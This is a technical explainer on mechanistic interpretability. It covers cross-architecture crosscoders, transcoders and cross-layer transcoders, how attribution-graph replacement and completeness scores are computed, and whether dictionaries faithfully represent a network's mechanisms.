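Models from different developers split text into different tokens and may have activations of different sizes. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, handle this by matching stretches of text and using each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, using 131,072 latents and an L0 of 200. They trained a standard crosscoder and a second one that reserves 5% of its latents for each model and forces those latents' decoder vectors for the other model to zero.

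| Crosscoder | Variance explained | Detection score | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 87.77% | 5.6% |
| With reserved latents | 81.7% | 87.78% | 5.0% |

The usual metrics don't distinguish these crosscoders. Decoder norms don't help either because, by construction, the reserved latents look exclusive to one model regardless of what they represent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. Then they steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If the effect doesn't transfer even with a map trained for the purpose, the latent is probably exclusive. Many more of the reserved latents got the highest exclusivity rating, while many of the standard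 crosscoder's supposedly exclusive latents had effects that transferred almost perfectly. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, reserving latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all 2,048. It usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if each check takes little effort, but reserving 5% of the latents creates more than 6,500 candidates per model, and they report that most don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

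The useful candidates included a Qwen latent that controls alignment with Chinese government positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A separate comparison revealed an unexpected latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Across three random seeds, the broad latent for Chinese government positions appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. A single run that finds no difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that they don't differ.

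A latent exclusive to one model doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. For example, Llama can encode the Chinese government's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's.

### Which scores to use for two models

The most informative scores for comparing models are the share of latents labelled model-specific that pass an independent test and the share of known changes that the method finds. Latent scaling can test the labels when the two models' activations are directly comparable, and the linear-map test can when they aren't. Models with deliberately implanted changes show how many known changes the method finds. Interventions should then confirm that the latents that passed affect behaviour, because a real difference in representation may have no visible effect. Variance explained is useful mainly for ruling out a crosscoder that didn't train properly.

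Explanation scores can help decide which latents to examine, but they don't yet show how crosscoders compare with transcoders. Minder and colleagues use them only to compare one crosscoder with another, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken, and Lindsey and colleagues compare crosscoders with SAEs only informally. So we can't assume that transcoders, which have higher explanation scores than SAEs, would also score higher than crosscoders. Anyone testing this directly would also have to decide which layer's text and activations to use for a latent that belongs to many layers.

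## Why does circuit tracing use transcoders, and how are its graphs scored?

Tracing a circuit requires working out how much each latent contributes to later latents and, through them, to the model's output. With transcoders, this takes one multiplication per pair of latents, because the transcoder replaces the MLP between them. SAEs leave the MLP in the path, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

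### How one latent affects another

Take two transcoder latents at the same token, $i$ in an earlier layer and $j$ in a later one. Latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and writes along its decoder direction $d_i$. Latent $j$ has encoder direction $e_j$, so its value before the nonlinearity is $e_j\cdot x + b_j$, where $x$ is the residual stream at its layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so the earlier MLP's output is one of the terms in $x$. The transcoder approximates that output as a sum of terms $z_i d_i$, so latent $i$ contributes

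$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Dunefsky and colleagues derived this result. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the product $d_i\cdot e_j$ depends only on the trained weights. If the product is 0.5, latent $i$ adds 2 to latent $j$ when $z_i = 4$ and adds 3 when $z_i = 6$, on any prompt.

Now suppose that $i$ belongs to an SAE on an MLP's input and $j$ to an SAE on the same MLP's output, $y$. The usual estimate of the effect is

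$$z_i\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i} = z_i\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}.$$

The last factor is the slope of the MLP, which depends on which neurons are active. For example, suppose the MLP has one ReLU neuron and latent $i$ adds 3 to its input. If the rest of the input is 1, the latent raises the neuron's output from 1 to 4. If the rest is −5, the output is zero with or without the latent.

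One can still measure the effect on a particular prompt, or average it over many, but neither gives a rule for all inputs. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one prompt. One can't tell from that prompt whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

The transcoder result holds under these assumptions:

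- Latent $j$ is active, so its ReLU passes the sum on unchanged.
- Its bias, which is the same for every input, doesn't count as anyone's contribution.
- The transcoder is a good approximation of the earlier MLP.
- The model's normalization before each MLP only multiplies the vector by a constant, which one can measure on the prompt.
- When the effect passes from one token to another, the attention scores stay fixed.

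In the last case, an attention head multiplies $d_i$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and by the score $s$ it gives the earlier token, so the contribution becomes $s\,z_i\,(W_{OV}\,d_i)\cdot e_j$. The score and the normalization constant change from prompt to prompt, while the part that comes from the weights stays the same.

That part is useful because it can be calculated without any text. For instance, multiplying a latent's encoder direction by every token's embedding shows which tokens would activate it directly. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT2-small by tracing latents without reading the passages that activated them. For one latent in layer 8, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

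A large product doesn't prove that the model uses a connection, though. Two latents that are never active in the same text can still have directions that overlap by chance. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections in an 18-layer research model against about 150 million tokens. Even among the connections with the largest positive products, many joined latents that were never active together. This is one reason they mostly trace circuits on single prompts, where only the active latents matter.

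### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replace all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and leave attention unchanged. They call the result a replacement model. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were moderately difficult prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model often fails because each layer's errors change the inputs to the next layer and build up.

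To study one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization constants.
2. Freeze both at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction.

The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on the prompt it was built for, because it includes corrections for the dictionary's errors. Even a useless dictionary would produce this match if the corrections were large enough, so the dictionary's quality has to be judged by how much the output depends on the corrections.

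An attribution graph represents this model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. Each edge is the contribution of one node to another, calculated as above. A CLT latent writes to several layers, so its direct effect on a later latent is calculated from the sum of its decoder vectors for all the layers in between. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold.

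Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node ends there. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request spelled in garbled letters. They couldn't find out what had activated the refusal latents, because nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. In a pruned graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to latents that promote "DAG".

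Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but the graph then doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that token because it also followed "Aunt".

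A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread attributes attention scores to latents from SAEs trained on the residual stream. It explains that transcoders alone aren't enough to track which attention heads carry an edge. Transcoders simplify the path through the MLPs, but a full account of a circuit may still need SAEs.

### Circuits made from SAE latents

SAE latents can also form circuits, though the connections hold only for the inputs tested. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then looked for the latents involved in subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".

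To measure a latent's importance, they run the model on one prompt, set the latent to its value on the other, and record how much the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" changes. Doing this separately for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the changes from gradients. Because the gradients pass through the MLPs, whose slopes vary with the input, for most results they average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

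They also keep the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, so latents and errors together still make up the original activations. The errors held 1% to 15% of the variance. To score a circuit $C$, they replace everything outside it with its average value and compare the result with the full model $M$ and an empty circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the log-probability difference, averaged over the prompts. If it is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. SAE circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison favours the SAE circuits, because a single error node can contain a lot of information.

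They therefore also removed the error nodes. Removing the errors in MLP and attention outputs did moderate damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. This is consistent with Gemma Scope, where residual-stream SAEs increased loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs. Transcoders have another advantage for circuit tracing because each one's errors are confined to one MLP's output.

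Both methods use error nodes to keep the graph consistent with the real model. Marks and colleagues delete the error nodes and measure how well the model still performs, while Ameisen and colleagues keep them and calculate how much influence comes from them. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. The scores for attribution graphs apply much the same idea to transcoders.

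### Calculating the replacement and completeness scores

Both scores start with the absolute value of each edge weight, divided by the total for all edges into the same node so that each node's incoming weights add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of these normalized weights along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all paths from the first to the second.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score asks, for each node, what share $f_v$ of its incoming influence doesn't come directly from error nodes. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence $B_v$ on the output:

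$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_v f_v}{\sum_v B_v}.$$

Suppose 0.7 of the influence on an output comes from one latent and 0.3 from an error node, while 0.8 of the influence on that latent comes from a token and 0.2 from another error node. Only one path leads from the token to the output, so the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The error nodes account for the other 0.44, of which 0.3 reaches the output directly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 passes through the latent.

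For completeness, the output has weight 1 and a share of 0.7, while the latent has weight 0.7 and a share of 0.8. The score is

$$\frac{1\times 0.7 + 0.7\times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.26}{1.7} \approx 0.74.$$

Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. At the output, influence that passes through the latent counts as coming from the latent, even though some of it began as an error.

This difference grows with the length of the path. If every node takes 90% of its influence from sources other than errors, completeness is 0.90 for any number of steps, but the replacement score is 0.81 for a path of two steps and 0.53 for six. A dictionary with shorter paths can therefore have a higher replacement score even if its errors are no smaller at any step.

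Ignoring signs can also make a dictionary look better than it is, because latents that largely cancel out make the error seem less important. Suppose a latent receives inputs of 5 and −4 from two other latents and 1 from an error node, for a net value of 2. The error supplies half of the net value but only 1/10 of the influence, which is calculated from absolute values.

Like FVU, the replacement score means little without L0. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph made from all of an MLP's neurons has a replacement score of 1, because nothing is left for error nodes. That score isn't informative, because the graph has too many active units to read.

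Pruning also lowers completeness, because the removed nodes count as errors when the pruned graph is scored. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. Published averages often describe unpruned graphs, so the pruned graph a person reads is less complete than the dictionary's published score suggests.

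### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT for the 18-layer model with a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million latents in total. They list scores for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
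| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

This is a single example, but the paper also charts averages over 260 prompts, which show the same pattern. It describes switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs as the biggest improvement from any choice of method.

Path length could explain most of the gap between the replacement scores in the table. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step preserved the fraction given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$, close to the measured scores. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines data from two prompts. But the explanation is consistent with the small difference in completeness, which suggests that the CLT's individual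 latents are hardly better explained by their inputs than those of per-layer transcoders.

The paths are shorter because one CLT latent can replace several per-layer latents. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path through the per-layer transcoders had seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1. Shorter paths make the graph much easier to read and remove the risk that one missing latent breaks the chain. But they also give the CLT a different causal structure from the model's, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that CLTs can misrepresent deep circuits as shallow ones.

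Equal size here means an equal number of latents, which favours the CLT because it has about nine times as many decoder weights. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. That supports using CLTs, but their advantage is smaller than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 suggests.

They also measured how understandable the latents were, using two scores calculated with a language model. Both scores improved as the CLTs grew, although the larger ones also trained for longer. CLTs scored better than per-layer transcoders, and both scored much better than the model's neurons with weak activations set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results are more favourable to neurons, at least for the neurons' strongest activations.

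These tests cover single latents, but reading a graph also involves grouping them. Ameisen and colleagues grouped related latents by hand, and they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Some of the latents they included were polysemantic, such as one in a graph about Michael Jordan that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They didn't score the groups, so neither the graph scores nor the interpretability scores show whether the finished diagram is a fair summary.

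### The replications of 2025

Later that year, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published replications on smaller, public models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graphs again made sense on the whole, though some parts were uninterpretable. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", for example, Gemma 2 2B first activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas straight to Austin. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that they blocked the trace.

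Their comparison on GPT-2 was fairer to per-layer transcoders because it roughly matched the number of parameters. Each per-layer transcoder had 131,072 latents, while the CLT had 32,768 per layer. The CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, as they did on Llama 3.2 1B. The per-layer transcoders weren't dramatically worse, which makes them a sensible choice for anyone who doesn't have the resources to train a CLT.

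Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that, for a graph of a given size, training a denser dictionary and pruning its graphs worked better than training a very sparse one and leaving its graphs unpruned. They estimate that L0 during training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of latents per token wanted in the pruned graph. A comparison at a very low L0 may therefore favour a dictionary that isn't the best one to use in practice.

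*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, where its CLTs explain 70% to 80% of the variance. Both scores are higher than those for the telephone prompt, but the models, prompts and sparsity all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that its CLTs are better.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) measured how well an image model classified pictures after either kind of transcoder replaced some of its MLPs. The two kinds performed very similarly. Both kept performance close to the original model's when they replaced only late layers, and both lowered it when they replaced every layer at all positions. Testing the model's output may therefore not distinguish two dictionaries whose graphs look quite different.

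A closer match to human expectations isn't guaranteed either. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* concluded that CLTs can find interesting structure with little guidance but may break a mechanism down differently from the model. Its example was how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some latents promoted suitable numbers for a narrow range of starting years. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

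### Lower error doesn't always give better circuits

FVU takes much less compute to calculate than a set of attribution graphs, so it would be useful if it predicted the graphs' scores. In the replications, it predicted them for dictionaries of the same architecture, where squared error and the replacement score were highly correlated. The relationship changed between architectures, as the results for skip transcoders showed.

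Preserving the model's predictions isn't a reliable guide either. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues finetuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 partly on KL divergence, with all of them in place at once. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The transcoders may have learned to correct one another's errors, as in the experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues. This wouldn't improve an attribution graph's score, because the graph corrects each layer's error separately.

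The most striking mismatch comes from a November 2026 study by researchers at ByteDance and two universities. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. All four had 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. They differed in how they chose the active latents:

- **Per-Layer TopK** activates the 10 strongest latents in every layer, 360 in total. Despite its name, it is a cross-layer transcoder.
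- **Cross-Layer TopK** ranks the latents of all layers together and activates the 360 strongest, so difficult layers can have more.
- **Cross-Layer BatchTopK** also shares its budget between the tokens in a training batch. Afterwards it uses a fixed threshold for each latent, which left only 289 active on average.
- **JumpReLU** learns its thresholds under a sparsity penalty. Its target was also 360, but it ended training with 452.

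To rank latents, Cross-Layer TopK multiplies each activation by the length of everything the latent would write. It gave most of the middle layers 12 to 14 latents and the last layer fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues then built attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts with each CLT:

| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
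| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

Cross-Layer TopK is best on all three measures of quality. The other CLTs rank in opposite orders by FVU and by replacement score. JumpReLU, for example, leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score, ahead of Per-Layer TopK.

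Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's result to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. Some of this may be a real benefit, since more latents can account for more of the relevant inputs. But the score ignores signs, so some could also come from extra latents that cancel each other out, which raise the score without reducing any error. The study doesn't separate these two effects.

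But the number of latents may not be the whole explanation. Cross-Layer BatchTopK had 20% fewer active latents than Per-Layer TopK and a higher FVU, yet their replacement scores were practically equal. Only Per-Layer TopK has a fixed budget for each layer, while JumpReLU, Cross-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer BatchTopK can give some layers more latents than others. A fixed budget may harm circuits more than it harms average reconstruction.

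FVU and the replacement score can disagree because they weight errors differently. Zhuo and colleagues average FVU equally over all 36 layers, while a graph gives more weight to the layers and tokens that influence the output. FVU also counts errors in every direction equally, while an error affects a graph only as much as later latents or the output respond to its direction.

A small difference in FVU can accompany a larger difference in a graph's replacement score. With the same number of active latents, Cross-Layer TopK had an FVU only 0.57 percentage points lower than Per-Layer TopK, but its replacement score was 0.040 higher. It reconstructed the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK and the last nine worse. If the earlier layers matter more for these circuits, an average over layers would understate the improvement.

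The gap between JumpReLU and Per-Layer TopK is less certain, because it is only 0.012 and Zhuo and colleagues give no margin of error. If the difference varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error over 100 prompts would be 0.005, and the gap would probably be real. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap could easily be due to chance. But even a tie would count against using FVU as a stand-in, since JumpReLU left 4.5 percentage points more of the variance unexplained.

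The study's JumpReLU baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be, since 41% of its latents were dead, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods. In the GPT-2 replications, JumpReLU CLTs performed best, although they needed more careful tuning. Better tuning might greatly reduce the baseline's FVU, so the study isn't strong evidence against JumpReLU in general.

FVU is therefore a reasonable way to choose between training runs that share an architecture and an L0. Choosing between architectures requires building the graphs on the same prompts and with the same number of active latents. For these four CLTs, that would mean retraining JumpReLU until it actually activates 360 latents per token, or giving the TopK methods 452. If JumpReLU then fell behind Per-Layer TopK, its extra latents would explain the reversal. If it stayed ahead, the cause would more likely be how each method divides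 its latents between layers.

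## Can a dictionary score well and still describe the wrong mechanism?

A dictionary can match a network's activations perfectly and still compute them differently, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps. A dictionary is mechanistically faithful only if it uses the same steps as the network. FVU and loss increase don't measure this, and researchers have built small networks with known circuits in which a dictionary reconstructs everything using the wrong steps.

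Equally accurate networks can differ in the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were always right. To find which hidden units carried the answer, the researchers copied in the activations of a group of units from a run on another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. The smallest group that reliably changed the output this way had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in 1.

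### A transcoder that memorizes one input

Olah extends the absolute-value network from a single number to a vector $x$, so that each output $y_i$ is $|x_i|$. Most entries of $x$ are zero, and the rest are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such vectors learns almost exactly the right solution, which has two latents for each entry, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$.

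Olah then makes one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The network has no special mechanism for $p$, but the transcoder learns one, a latent that adds

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the latent's value on $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes exactly the right output. On an input with only one nonzero entry, $p\cdot x$ is at most 1 and the latent is inactive.

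Training for sparsity favors this solution. The correct mechanism needs three active latents on $p$, while the memorizing solution needs only one, which lowers the average L0 by 0.1 if $p$ is 5% of the data. This reduction requires the ordinary latents to be inactive on $p$, and Olah found that they had rotated so that they were. For instance, a latent that computes $x_1 - \tfrac12(x_2 + x_3)$ is zero on $p$ but still equals $x_1$ when the other two entries are zero. It is wrong when two entries are present at once. If $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, it gives 0.4 instead of 0.6. Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so the errors hardly affect the average FVU.

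Memorization required both repetition and sparsity pressure, and its extent depended on the product of the two. Web text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences. But a language model may have memorized those passages itself, in which case a latent for them would be faithful.

### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The memorizing latent gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. In the network, raising $x_1$ slightly raises only $y_1$. With the latent above, it raises $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ equally. For these three entries, the Jacobians at $p$ are

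$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output error is zero, but the squared difference between the Jacobians is 6.

Olah proposes adding this squared difference to the training loss. Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much compute, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing latent, but some ordinary latents stayed slightly rotated.

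Olah presents the work as preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder can match the Jacobian artificially by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. A perfect match may also be undesirable when features are in superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a good explanation should leave out.

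It is therefore hard to judge the cosine similarity of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP in Gemma 3 4B. But they found that in later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did, so training the transcoder to imitate the MLP's outputs gave no advantage in matching the Jacobian there.

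### Two steps rewritten as one

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP and has to produce the right activations immediately after it, which limits how far it can depart from the model's mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because its early latents can write the output of a later layer directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that a CLT can therefore skip a step in the model's computation.

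They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. The second layer has a single neuron,

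$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only when both XORs are true. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate the picture.

Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer and never activating any in the second. Four of the eight responded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the final answer directly. A set of per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but its second-layer latents read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

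A complete lookup table makes the incentive easy to calculate. It has one first-layer latent for each of the 12 inputs with at least one true XOR. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. It writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ all at once. If the decoders have biases, so that a value of zero needs no active latent, the options compare as follows:

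| CLT | Latents in layer 1 | Latents in layer 2 | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the five neurons | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The trained CLT | 8 | 0 | about 2 |
| Complete lookup table | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |

All three are perfect on the 16 inputs, and the lookup table is the sparsest. But the trained CLT was less sparse than a copy of the neurons, so training hadn't found the sparsest solution. The experiment shows that a CLT can learn the shortcut, but comparing L0 doesn't explain why this one did.

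### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

Lange and colleagues' explanation is that training penalizes a CLT very little for writing to additional layers. TopK doesn't penalize this at all, because it limits only the number of active latents. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends on the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of $\sqrt 4 = 2$, while four separate latents that each write with length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4.

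They propose summing the lengths for each layer instead, as the original crosscoder loss does, so that both options would count as 4. In the online discussion of the work, one reader reported that this made little difference to how L0 was spread over the layers in CLTs for Qwen 3.

The shape of the penalty may be the reason. These CLTs calculate it by applying tanh, which levels off at 1, to each latent's activation times its decoder length. With activations of 1 and no further scaling, the shortcut latent's penalty is $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$ under the usual rule and $\tanh 4 \approx 1.00$ under the proposed one. Four separate latents have a total penalty of $4\tanh 1 \approx 3.05$ under either rule, so the proposed rule removes almost none of the shortcut's advantage in this example.

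Another reader objected that one layer is enough to compute this function, and asked whether it matters which circuit we see. Lange replied that no one-layer CLT could be faithful here, because the real circuit has two separate steps and a CLT is meant to teach us how the model solved the task. This seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a model reasons through intermediate steps or has memorized its answers, since a lookup table would hide that difference.

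### Signs of the same problem in language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on the same 100 million tokens. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced contributions to the most likely next token on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the CLT's contributions came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contributions built up steadily with depth.

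Both patterns fit the theory, but neither proves that the CLTs are wrong. CLTs are meant to represent a persistent feature only once, where it first appears, and that alone would shift activity towards the early layers. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams with different training recipes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public CLTs, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the same ambiguity applies, because a latent that correctly combines the work of several MLPs wouldn't closely match a single neuron either.

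The most detailed case is the MIT software licence, in which Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains latents that promote forms of the word "sell" and latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs by promoting more of them. In this graph, the model appears to rely largely on general grammar and to use memory to choose the particular word. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list latents. Its main latents connect mostly to early ones that identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere, which suggests pure memorization.

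Lange and colleagues found the verb-list latents active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against the latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The model therefore seems to have a general feature that the CLT graph leaves out. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could still be right about this passage and that the intermediate step in the per-layer transcoders could be spurious, because nobody knows the true circuit.

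### Splitting the weights instead

One way to avoid a replacement with its own mechanism is to decompose the network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one, as a transcoder latent does, but the pieces feed into the network's own nonlinear functions. A second network estimates which pieces are needed on each token. Training then switches off the other pieces, wholly or partly, in both random combinations and those chosen to do the most damage, and penalizes any resulting change in the model's output.

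VPD discourages decompositions that act as lookup tables. Suppose a decomposition replaced one general mechanism with 100 specialized pieces, one for each of 100 inputs. Keeping only the right piece would give the right output. But VPD also tests what happens when some of the other 99 pieces stay switched on, and they would distort the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same 67-million-parameter language model. They trained VPD at four sizes, from about 19,000 to 156,000 available pieces. At every size, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were live, meaning active at least once in a million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. For per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, they compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Nearly all the latents were live at both sizes, so the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to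 the dictionary.

The number of live latents in a transcoder is a poor estimate of how many mechanisms a network has, because it depends heavily on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Much of the growth in live latents seems to come from splitting. In the smaller per-layer dictionary, 57.0% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run when matched against the largest.

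The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a piece with no close match also counts as not having split. The number of VPD pieces was stable across random seeds, but the pieces themselves varied a lot. The average similarity of the best matches between seeds was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on squared error.

The results also don't show that the network has 6,500 to 7,000 mechanisms. VPD's loss penalizes using many pieces, and a different definition of "live" gives 9,972 for the main run. The pieces cover attention as well as the MLPs, so only the trend can be compared with the transcoders, not the totals.

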